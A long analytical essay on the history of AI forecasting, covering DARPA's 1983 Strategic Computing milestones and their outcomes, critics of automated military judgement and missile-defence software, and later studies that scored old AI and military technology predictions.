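DARPA scaled up from laboratory experiments to estimate that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. It did not print the calculation, but one experiment it described shows roughly how such a calculation would work. A university robot drove itself down a corridor, stopping after every metre to analyse the scene again. Each analysis took 15 minutes.

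At 60 km/h a vehicle covers 16.7 metres a second, so it has 0.06 seconds for each metre. To analyse every metre in the same way, it would need a computer faster by a factor of

900 / 0.06 = 15,000

If the laboratory's computer performed a million instructions a second, as was typical of AI researchers' machines, the vehicle would need 15 billion, which is within DARPA's range. The most powerful conventional computers of 1983 performed 30 to 40 million. The vehicle's computers also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

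Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA said the vehicle's long-range objectives would require a trillion operations a second. It called this a millionfold improvement over affordable machines running at less than 100 million. A trillion is only 10,000 times 100 million, so the millionfold figure makes sense only if DARPA was comparing it with a computer that did about a million operations a second.

The bigger problem is that the scaling assumes a road at 60 km/h is no harder to interpret than a corridor, which makes the estimate too low. It also assumes that the vehicle would keep using the corridor robot's method, which could make the estimate far too high. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of autobahn, using a small set of 16-bit microprocessors. Their program predicted where the edges of the road would appear next and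 processed only small windows of the image around them. An autobahn is an unusually easy road, and the van could not have found its way through a forest. Still, it exceeded the road speed DARPA had scheduled for 1990 with a tiny fraction of the computing that DARPA thought necessary.

### Adding 20 per cent to the experts

DARPA set the vision milestones in nearly the opposite way to a Delphi study. Clint Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, and Ronald Ohlander, who ran AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought the answers too conservative and added about 20 per cent to the researchers' numbers. According to Roland and Shiman, the researchers objected strenuously, and Kelly compromised on a schedule that they still found too hard, though he thought it too easy. The dates that the programme missed were therefore more ambitious than the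 researchers' own forecasts.

DARPA then awarded the contracts in the wrong order. In August 1984, it chose Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, to build the vehicle for $10.6 million over 42 months. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Rochester did not receive their vision contracts until January 1985. MIT got its contract that August, and three more groups got theirs in 1986. DARPA also added a public demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one it had planned. Martin Marietta had to show a vehicle before most of the researchers who were supposed to supply its technology had begun work, so it bought nearly everything off the shelf.

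### The land vehicle

The vehicle was a fibreglass box on eight wheels, 14 feet long and 10 feet high, with a single forward-facing video camera. An image processor enhanced the camera's pictures, and a program from the University of Maryland traced the edges of the road. The computer used these edges to calculate points along the centre of the road and plotted them in three dimensions. A second program checked the points against earlier ones and worked out a path. A third compared the path with the vehicle's position, measured by a gyroscopic compass and odometers, and steered. If the vision program failed, the vehicle could use stored data for up to a quarter of the distance.

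In May 1985 the vehicle drove 1,016 metres near Denver in 1,060 seconds, averaging 3.5 km/h rather than the 5 km/h its engineers had planned. It covered 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the course, under visual control. DARPA claimed that it had gone 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. The run was a clear success by the rules of the demonstration, but the vision program produced only 238 descriptions of the road, about one every four and a half seconds. At that rate, a vehicle moving at 60 km/h would have travelled 74 metres between descriptions.

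The next demonstration, due that November, was harder. The vehicle had to reach 10 km/h on the straights, take a sharp bend at 3 km/h, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back, following its vision program throughout. Martin Marietta added a laser scanner that measured distances, which proved useful for finding the road as well as obstacles. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road course of about 4.5 km, with a top speed of around 20 km/h. That August, using software from Hughes, it crossed about 600 metres of rough country with ravines, rocks and bushes at roughly 3 km/h, short of DARPA's objective of 5 km/h for the year.

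These results were respectable but fragile. A program that had worked one day could fail the next because a change in the light, a shadow or mud on the asphalt made the road look different. DARPA ended the effort in 1988, so it never tested the vehicle against the objectives for 1989 and 1990. Two more years probably would not have made much difference, because the vehicle would have had to quadruple its road speed.

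The demonstrations caused part of the trouble. Ohlander had worried from the start that Martin Marietta would be too busy preparing for them to try out experimental software, so he paid Carnegie Mellon to develop a smaller, cheaper research vehicle. That work lasted much longer. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for about 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, while people worked the pedals.

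Some of the vehicle's builders remember it more kindly. FlightGlobal, reporting on a 25th-anniversary celebration held by Martin Marietta's successor company, says the vehicle's electronics had to be packed in dry ice. It still calls the project successful despite its slowness, and credits it with helping to prepare the way for later ground robots. The project did help, but DARPA had scheduled a scout that could find its way across 50 km of country, and the builders had produced a test vehicle for following roads.

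### Speech ahead of schedule, text far behind

Speech researchers did best against the plan. The objective for 1988 was a program that recognised sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary after adapting to the speaker. That year Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx program at Carnegie Mellon beat the objective on the hardest point by recognising speech from people it had not been trained on. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, it got roughly 96 per cent of the words right when a simple grammar limited which words could come next.

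The objective of recognizing 10,000 words by 1992 didn't specify an error rate, so whether anybody met it depends on how many errors are allowed. In November 1992 DARPA tested speech recognition programs on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. On the larger vocabulary, the best programs got more than one word in ten wrong. The speakers were reading aloud in quiet rooms, although DARPA had wanted a machine that could cope with moderate noise.

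The plan's most successful forecast, on speech recognition, came true partly through a method that DARPA had not stressed. DARPA had expected progress to depend heavily on a better understanding of the sounds of speech, but Sphinx relied more on statistics, estimating from thousands of recorded sentences how likely each sound was to follow another. The researchers also had an agreed test, which researchers in the 1970s had lacked.

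Programs that read text did much worse. DARPA wanted one that could find the key events in a report and store them, with at least 95 per cent accuracy. It later ran contests on almost the same task. In 1991 and 1992 the programs read news reports about terrorism in Latin America and recorded on forms who had attacked whom, where and with what. The best got a little over half of the information right. A person reading "the mayor escaped unhurt when his car exploded" knows, without being told, that somebody probably planted a bomb and that the mayor was the target. For programs, people had to write out that sort of common sense as rules in advance, and nobody could write enough of them.

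### The pilot's associate

Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas began work on competing versions of the pilot's associate in 1986. Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, who worked on the programme, described the design in 1991. One program assessed the situation outside the aircraft, and another assessed the state of the aircraft's own systems. A third planned the whole mission, and a fourth planned responses to immediate threats. A fifth managed what the pilot saw and heard.

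The fifth program had to work out what the pilot was doing from his actions, because a pilot in combat has no time to explain himself to a computer. If he turned towards an enemy aircraft and selected a missile, for instance, he was probably attacking, so the associate could show him the information he needed to attack and hold back a message about fuel. If he turned away, the fuel message might be the most important one to show him.

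The early demonstrations of the Pilot's Associate took place in simulators, and the programs could not keep up with a fight in real time. Lockheed's later version was much faster and impressed people as a simulation. But the system did not reach a fighter squadron, and the Air Force never ran the test DARPA had promised, which would have compared pilots flying real aircraft over a combat range with and without it. The Army flew a related system on a modified Apache helicopter in the late 1990s.

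Brooks had advised starting with a modest version in real aircraft, but DARPA's contractors built an ambitious one in simulators. The outcome fits his advice, although it doesn't prove that the modest version would have worked.

### Battle management at sea and on land

By 1983 the Navy's aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* already had an expert system on board. DARPA planned to build on that work and to use the Pacific Fleet's command centre in Hawaii.

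The most practical result was a program called FRESH, which the fleet's staff in Hawaii used from the later 1980s. If a destroyer reported that its sonar had failed, FRESH could work out how this affected the readiness of its group, search for ships that might replace it, and show how sending each one would affect the rest of the schedule. Officers had previously spent hours doing this by hand. The program succeeded because the Navy already kept records of its ships' locations and condition, and because the choices were limited. Other programs in the same effort assessed the fleet's strength and simulated campaigns.

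The Army's counterpart, AirLand Battle Management, was meant to help the staffs of large formations draft and compare battle plans, but it got only as far as prototypes. Neither service's commanders got the machine DARPA had described, which would infer the enemy's intentions from doubtful reports and learn from each phase of a battle. Brooks's doubts about the schedule proved right on this point.

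### DART and the thirty-year repayment

The best-known success of military AI in this period, a logistics planning program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), was not on the schedule. In 1983 DARPA had mentioned logistics only as one of several other fields that might use the technology developed for battle management. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States had to move an army to Saudi Arabia, including a corps from Germany. Contractors led by Bolt Beranek and Newman built DART for the planners within weeks.

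DART's basic function was to check whether a transport plan was possible. Suppose a plan calls for moving 6,000 vehicles from Germany to a Saudi port by day 40. Three ships are available, each can carry 1,000 vehicles, and the voyage takes 15 days each way. The first 3,000 vehicles arrive on day 15, the ships return to Germany on day 30, and the other 3,000 vehicles arrive on day 45, five days late. Adding a fourth ship still leaves 2,000 vehicles late. The planner needs six ships, a later deadline or fewer vehicles. Before DART, checking a plan with real cargoes, ports and aircraft took so long that planners could compare few alternatives. DART let them change a plan and see the consequences quickly.

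In their textbook, Russell and Norvig report that DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo at a time, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks. They also cite DARPA's claim that this one application had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. Another version of the claim dates the repayment to 1995, four years after the war, which would mean most of the savings came from peacetime use.

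Neither version includes an account of what the armed forces saved or what DARPA counted as AI. The definition of AI makes an enormous difference. Licklider had put ARPA's spending on basic AI research at more than $50 million up to 1975. Strategic Computing added about $1 billion, but much of that went on computers and chips. If the total for AI was a few hundred million dollars, the claim is conceivable, since saving one per cent of the Gulf War's cost of about $60 billion would have saved $600 million. If all of Strategic Computing counts, DART would have had to save far more. The saving also depends on how planners would have managed without DART, perhaps with more staff and a somewhat worse schedule. DART was plainly useful, but the agency that made the claim had an obvious interest in it, and it shouldn't be treated as an audited figure.

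By the early 1990s Strategic Computing had largely become a programme for supercomputers and networks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes this as a long way from advancing machine intelligence, but argues that calling the whole programme a failure would be misleading, because there are few ways to measure a programme with so many aims. That seems right about the billion dollars as a whole, which paid for some important work on parallel computers. The argument defends the forecasts less convincingly, because DARPA had specified speeds, vocabularies and dates so that people could measure its progress.

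### The critics' case against automatic judgement

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published the most influential criticism of the plan in 1984. They belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that had grown out of an electronic discussion at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Their main argument was that DARPA had misunderstood what makes computers unreliable, not that AI was too slow or too expensive.

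DARPA had argued that commanders needed intelligent machines because war was becoming faster and less predictable. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that computers are least reliable in unpredictable situations. A program does what its designers provided for, and people learn to trust it by testing it in conditions like those it will meet, but an enemy tries to create conditions that nobody provided for. Expert systems have the same problem, because their rules also come from situations that somebody has already thought about. More money and a longer schedule would let DARPA test more of the situations it had foreseen, but would not help with the dangerous ones, which it had not foreseen.

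Even the listed circumstances soon produce too many combinations to test. If 20 circumstances can each be present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and testing one a minute would take two years. With 40 circumstances, there are about a trillion, and the tests would take two million years. Engineers avoid testing every combination by assuming that most don't matter, and they are usually right. The radar's designers must have assumed something similar about groups of four aircraft.

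The critics were most worried about nuclear weapons. In its plan, DARPA called defence against nuclear missiles an extreme case in which people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, even though the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. Other members of the group objected to "killer robots" and asked how a driverless vehicle would recognise friendly troops or children. That objection had some basis, because DARPA described its vehicle mainly as a scout but also listed weapons delivery as a possible mission.

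DARPA's best reply, already in its plan, was that expert systems keep their rules in a form people can read and can explain how they reached a conclusion. If the radar had worked that way, a technician might have found the faulty rule and changed it on the spot, instead of waiting days for new software. DARPA also intended to test its machines first in simulators and then on ranges, and expected people to keep setting the objectives and making the important judgements.

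This is a good answer for radars and most other equipment an army uses every day. But someone can only correct a rule after noticing that it is wrong, and by then the radar has already lost four aircraft. In a nuclear war, there might be no chance to correct the rule and try again.

Cooper answered less well in person. At a Senate hearing on missile defence, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked him whether the president would have time to decide before an automatic system fired at rising Soviet missiles. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper called the question hypothetical, became irritated and raised more concerns than he settled. He privately did not believe in the missile shield himself.

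A better test of the argument came a month before DARPA issued its plan, although nobody in the West knew about it at the time. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was right; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The system's designers had not prepared it for this situation, and Petrov relied on common-sense reasoning about what a war would look like.

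The critics' argument is weaker on human error, because the fact that machines fail in unforeseen situations does not establish that people under stress will fail less often. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending to attack.

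Ornstein and his colleagues were largely right about the schedule. The land vehicle had trouble with ordinary shadows, even without an enemy trying to deceive it. The programs that became useful, such as FRESH and DART, worked with orderly records and gave their results to people who could reject them. The critics had shown that DARPA had no grounds for setting a date for reliability in unfamiliar situations, but not that such reliability was impossible.

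### Parnas and the missile shield

President Reagan announced his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles in March 1983, seven months before DARPA issued Strategic Computing. The government moved DARPA's missile-defence research, along with that of other agencies, into a separate Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, but the similar names and dates led many people to think that the two programmes were one. Both programmes also raised the question of whether anybody could trust the software.

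David Parnas was well placed to answer it. He had spent years improving the Navy's flight software and did not object to military work. In 1985 he joined a panel advising the new organisation on computing. He resigned that June and explained why in a series of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

Parnas began by explaining how software differs from most other engineering. If a bridge holds a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry, it will hold a 15-tonne one, because small changes in load have small effects. A program that tracks 10 targets and 20 targets may fail with 16, because a single wrong instruction can take effect at that number. Engineers therefore can't test a few cases and assume the program will work in all the cases between them. Large programs become dependable mainly through use, as people find faults and programmers correct them.

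A missile shield would offer no such opportunity. Its designers would not know in advance what the Soviet warheads and decoys looked like. Nobody could rehearse a full attack with real missiles, and the battle would be over in less than an hour, leaving no time for repairs. Parnas claimed that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software, not that it could never work. He concluded that the United States could not safely give up its other defences and the Soviet Union could not safely ignore the shield.

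Parnas didn't think AI would help. The rule-based programs that DARPA favoured grew by trial and error, as programmers added a rule whenever they found a case that went wrong. That may be reasonable for a medical advice program, which is used on new patients every day, but Parnas thought it was the worst possible method for a program that had to work the first time.

The members who stayed on the panel, under Danny Cohen, replied in a report at the end of 1985. They agreed that the tightly coordinated system in earlier studies would depend on software that nobody could build reliably, so they argued for a different design. If the shield were made of many groups of satellites that fought more or less independently, each group would need simpler software, engineers could test a single group, and the failure of one would not disable the others.

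Suppose there are three independent layers and each stops 90 per cent of the warheads that reach it. Of 10,000 warheads, 1,000 get past the first layer, 100 past the second and 10 past the third. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all three share a fault, for example because their programmers made the same wrong assumption about decoys, and that this fault would make them all useless. The expected number getting through is then

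0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 10 ≈ 510

Nearly all of these come from the shared fault. Dividing up the system protects it well against separate failures, but Parnas worried most about mistakes that its designers did not know they were making. The designers also could not measure that 5 per cent without a real attack.

The United States never built Reagan's shield, so no battle settled the argument. The cost and the end of the Cold War would probably have stopped it even with perfect software. A small defensive system did provide some evidence. Engineers had designed the Patriot missile to move around Europe and run for only hours at a time. In the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia ran continuously for about 100 hours. Its clock counted tenths of a second, which a binary computer can't store exactly, and it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. After 3.6 million ticks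 the error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

An incoming Scud travelled more than 500 metres in that time. On 25 February 1991 the system searched the wrong part of the sky for one, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers the day before the corrected software arrived.

The program used no AI, and the error was simple arithmetic. It remained in the program because nobody had expected the system to run for so long, which is the kind of mistake Parnas and Ornstein had described. Changing software quickly in the field, as DARPA had hoped to do, would have helped only if someone had understood the problem a day earlier.

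Smaller missile defences have since worked much better than a reader of Parnas might have expected. Israel's Iron Dome has intercepted thousands of rockets since 2011. Parnas had not claimed that missile-defence software in general can't be trusted, a claim that Iron Dome's record would make hard to defend. Iron Dome's engineers can study each attack and improve the program before the next, and a rocket that gets through does not destroy a city.

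## Studies that scored the old forecasts

One missed milestone is weak evidence about forecasters in general, so researchers need many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. Since the 1980s, several people have scored or reviewed collections of old forecasts. The published success rates range from 14 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, and differences in the scoring rules explain much of that gap.

### Samuel marks his own predictions

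Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program at IBM that was one of the first programs to learn from experience. In a 1964 article, he predicted what computers would be like in 1984. He compared his predictions with the results in *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983), a paper for AI researchers.

He had expected computers to be 100 to 1,000 times faster, a hundredth of the size and much cheaper, with large memories. He was right about all four, and prices had fallen by a factor of about 1,000. He had also expected computers to learn from experience and converse freely with their users, and on both points he called himself "completely wrong". He thought his AI predictions were nearly as far from coming true as they had been in 1963, although researchers had done far more good work than he had thought possible.

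One failed forecast was of a telephone service that would translate a conversation with only a slight delay. By 1983 Samuel thought the equipment was good enough to do this "if we only knew how". He still believed learning and conversation were the two most basic obstacles to progress, so he had identified the technology gaps correctly but misjudged how long it would take to close them.

His overall score depends on which predictions one counts. He got four of the six above right, or 67 per cent. He also recalled, and did not fault, his predictions about small personal computers working alongside giant ones, computerised accounting and automated industrial processes. Counting those as correct gives seven out of nine, or 78 per cent. But he admitted elsewhere in the talk that three others had not happened on time: telephone translation, the closing of most libraries, and home access to a central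 store of books and films. Including those gives seven out of twelve, or 58 per cent.

Even 58 per cent may be too high, because Samuel chose which predictions to discuss and marked them himself. He had predicted that computers would do "all" the world's accounting, which they were not doing in 1983. But he judged his most important predictions harshly, and his new predictions for 2000 reflect what he had learned. He described a pocket computer that would double as a telephone, but declined to predict how far AI would have advanced.

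### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a much larger sample. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of a range or the median answer of a survey. Michie's poll of 67 computer scientists therefore apparently counted as one prediction, with the same weight as one journalist's guess.

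The predicted dates differed widely, often by fifty years. Just over a third were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. A popular explanation is that such dates let a forecaster claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong during his career. Another theory is that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this theory, because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

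Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, but none could have succeeded by then. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so all the predictions for earlier years were wrong and the rest were still open. If such a machine was really due in 2040, and forecasters had spread their guesses sensibly around that year, the only guesses anyone could have scored in 2012 would have been those that were much too early. The sample is therefore good evidence that forecasters disagreed, but much weaker evidence of how accurate they were.

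Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like everybody else's. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) showed that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. The 62 entries marked "expert authority" covered experts who relied on intuition and laymen who relied on experts. Experts who gave an argument went into the other group. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups.

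In a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public. Armstrong then compared people by occupation. Of the researchers working on general AI, 54 per cent had predicted it within 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups were small, and the figures don't show who was right, but they undermine the claim that expertise made no difference to the dates.

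AI Impacts also cleaned up the list for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey medians, predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, and some entries that were not about general AI. It added a few predictions that the collectors had missed, leaving 65 instead of 95.

### Famous predictions under examination

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim about experts before Grace found the error. But most of the paper is case studies of five well-known predictions, and the error does not affect those.

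One forecast that Armstrong and colleagues assessed was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, which launched the field. The organisers expected ten men to make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one problem such as using language or forming concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judged this expectation badly wrong, though reasonable at the time because the organisers had long experience of turning complicated problems into simple models. Their verdict is debatable, because Newell and Simon brought their Logic Theorist to the meeting, and a program that proves theorems is arguably a significant advance. The proposal might therefore pass if judged only on what it promised, though it does badly if the organisers' confidence is taken into account.

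Kurzweil's predictions made a better test because he made many and set a date for them. In 1999 he published a book describing the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers made 531 judgements, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false and 172 false, and they could not classify the other 58.

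Kurzweil scores 27 per cent if only "true" counts and 43 per cent if "weakly true" is included. Leaving out the 58 unclassifiable judgements raises the second figure to 48 per cent (228 out of 473). In reviews he commissioned himself, he scored 94 per cent (102 out of 108) and 86 per cent (127 out of 147). Armstrong and colleagues still thought their lower figure impressive, because many of the predictions were quite specific. The gap between their score and those from Kurzweil's own reviews is a good reason not to rely on forecasters to mark their own work, even when they are as candid as Samuel.

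### How optimistic were the early forecasters?

Muehlhauser tried to find out whether the early forecasters deserved their reputation for being too optimistic. He read histories of the field, traced many well-known quotations to their original sources, and considered what he might have believed at the time, but he did not calculate a score.

He concluded that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His first guess assumed that somebody would build the brain within a century, which he thought more likely than not. It is easy to lose such a condition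 when copying a date into a table.

Other predictions were less reckless than their reputation suggests. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter's accuracy is doubtful, since he also claimed that SRI's robot Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Researchers who accept the quotation can count it as a clear failure by 1978. Otherwise they have to use Minsky's 1967 prediction that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was still optimistic but is much harder to score.

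There were also prominent sceptics. In 1963 Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had helped organise the Dartmouth meeting, wrote that first-rate translation would require machines to have some notion of meaning, and that this might take time and significant innovation. When Minsky bet in a 1961 discussion that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

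Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and after about 1973 specialists seldom discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The MIRI collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Muehlhauser believes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial expert systems, a much more modest goal.

Muehlhauser called his review incomplete and non-systematic, and another reader might have chosen different histories. He also sorted AI Impacts' 65 predictions into four groups, but the sizes he gives add up to 75. The last group probably had 19 predictions rather than 29, because he says the first three, with 46 between them, make up about 70 per cent of the total. A more important problem is that the group of early AI scientists has only five predictions, far too few to establish how optimistic a whole generation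 was.

### Military forecasts for 2020

The collections above covered AI or computers in general. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covered weapons and other equipment. Kott and Perconti, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. They took them from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army project and a novel by an Army intelligence officer.

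Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements anywhere from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four of them judging each one. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had built and successfully tested a complete system, was selling one, or was using one, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements, giving special consideration to the scientists who knew most about the subject.

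The average mark was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also reported that 66 of the 81 statements (81 per cent) scored at least half a mark. Fifty-nine (73 per cent) scored more than half. They got their highest figure, 89 per cent, by counting the 72 statements that described a line of research still active and making progress, whether or not the equipment existed.

The forecasts did best on information technology. Statements about sensors averaged 0.95, cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, and command and control 0.81. Statements about weapons aimed at targets in plain view averaged only 0.50. Overall, the 38 statements about information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti found the same pattern in a 2002 study by Richard Albright, who examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications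 were correct, but fewer than half in any other field. Albright argued that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Samuel was right about hardware for much the same reason.

These figures are much weaker evidence about AI. Kott and Perconti had no separate category for autonomous machines and grouped unmanned vehicles with other vehicles. Most markers gave full marks to predictions of robotic ground scouts and of tanks, guns or mortars that would "operate unmanned". But a tank steered by radio would fulfil the forecast even if it could not recognise an enemy for itself, which SRI's sentry had to do. The command and control statements were mostly about collecting and displaying information, not about judging what the enemy intended.

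Several choices probably made the score higher. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to score, and they did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict. Some of the predictions were also easy. One source predicted a stealthy cruise missile in 1996, when the US Air Force already had one. The list also included two contradictory predictions, that an electromagnetic gun would fly on a gunship and that no such guns would be available on land or in the air, so at least one was bound to earn some credit.

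They also removed the forecasters' caveats, treating a statement that a technology might be available if research went well as a prediction that it would be. This unfairly penalizes careful forecasters when the technology doesn't become available and gives them too much credit when it does.

### How the marking rule changes the score

Kott and Perconti contrast their results with a 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues, in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Fye's group counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened near the predicted year, and the margin on either side was 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, the margin is about seven years, so the technology would have to arrive between 2013 and 2027. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would fail under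 Fye's rule but get full marks from Kott and Perconti.

Even a small set of forecasts can produce a wide range of scores. Suppose a panel in 1964 made 20 forecasts for 1984, of which eight came true on time, five came true up to ten years late, three never came true, and four were too vague to judge.

| Marking rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vague forecasts count as wrong | 8 / 20 | 40% |
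| Leave out vague forecasts | 8 / 16 | 50% |
| Leave out vague forecasts, and give half a mark for late arrivals | (8 + 2.5) / 16 | 66% |
| Leave out vague forecasts, and give full marks for late arrivals | 13 / 16 | 81% |

The panel's knowledge is the same in every row. Giving half a mark for technology that arrived late may suit a research manager who wants to know whether he paid for the right work, but it would not suit an officer who disposed of his old equipment in 1984 because the panel had told him its replacement would be ready. Leaving out vague forecasts also rewards vagueness, because a forecaster can protect his score by being precise only when he is sure.

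### Why bold predictions survive

A good scoring method can't correct for forecasts that never reached the sample. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect early dates to be published more often than late ones. People tend to publish opinions that will surprise others. Somebody who expects intelligent machines in ten years also has more reason to write about them than somebody who expects them in a hundred. And an author writing about life in 1990 will mention a machine he expects by 1985 but may not mention one he expects in 2010.

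The published record can greatly overstate researchers' optimism if optimists are more likely to publish their forecasts. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect a machine within 15 years and the other 80 expect it later. If half of the optimists publish a date but only one in 20 of the others does, readers will see ten early dates and four late ones. About 71 per cent of the published forecasts will be optimistic, although only 20 per cent of the researchers are.

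There is some evidence that this happened. In AI Impacts' cleaned list, all six predictions made before 1980 gave human-level AI less than 30 years, which was the median for the whole list. If each early forecaster had been equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of all six falling below it would have been

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent

But in Michie's poll, by Muehlhauser's figures, only 27 per cent of respondents expected such a machine within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years. The people who made public predictions were evidently more optimistic than many of their colleagues.

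AI Impacts compared later public predictions with surveys of similar people, and estimated very roughly that the public predictions were early by less than a decade. Surveys of researchers are also biased, because people who expect quick progress in a field are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this may make researchers' predictions too early "by roughly decades".

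Cautious military forecasts were also harder to find and quote. Simon announced his ten-year predictions in a lecture and published them in a journal. SRI's warning that the Army could not start developing some machines until 2000 appeared in a long plan for the Army, and Everett's remark that autonomous machines would matter "at some time" appeared in an appendix to a Pentagon report.

Some cautious opinions do not fit into a table of dates. McCarthy estimated that general intelligence would take between five and five hundred years, by which he meant that nobody knew. Armstrong's rule of taking the middle of a range would turn this into 252 years, and the table would list it as an extremely pessimistic forecast.

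### When experts were too cautious

More recently, panels have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve people's forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Among other things, they predicted how well AI systems would do on standard tests.

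In September 2025 the Institute compared these forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to AI systems doing as well as they did by the summer of 2025.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
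| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given these results a probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. For the Olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent has a Brier score of (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3 per cent has a score of (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

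The four errors were related, because better language models raise the scores on all four tests. One wrong assumption about how fast the models would improve could explain most of the error. The superforecasters' figures imply a chance of only about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation treats the results as independent. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected clean hydrogen to become cheap sooner than it did.

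Anyone who had learned from the failures of the 1950s and 1960s to distrust rapid early progress could easily have made this mistake. Forecasters selected for optimism also did better than one might expect. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the heads of AI companies are bullish and need to raise money, but still counts them among the people who were most right about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic.

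The tournament's methods fixed some faults of the early panels. RAND had asked about "widespread" automatic management without defining the term. The Institute asked about scores on named tests and could later check the answers, as Sackman had wanted. Participants gave probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single date. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* adds that they may have spent more time thinking and writing about their forecasts than earlier forecasters, and that they had an incentive to be accurate. Firschein's panelists, by contrast, had sometimes answered half-heartedly.

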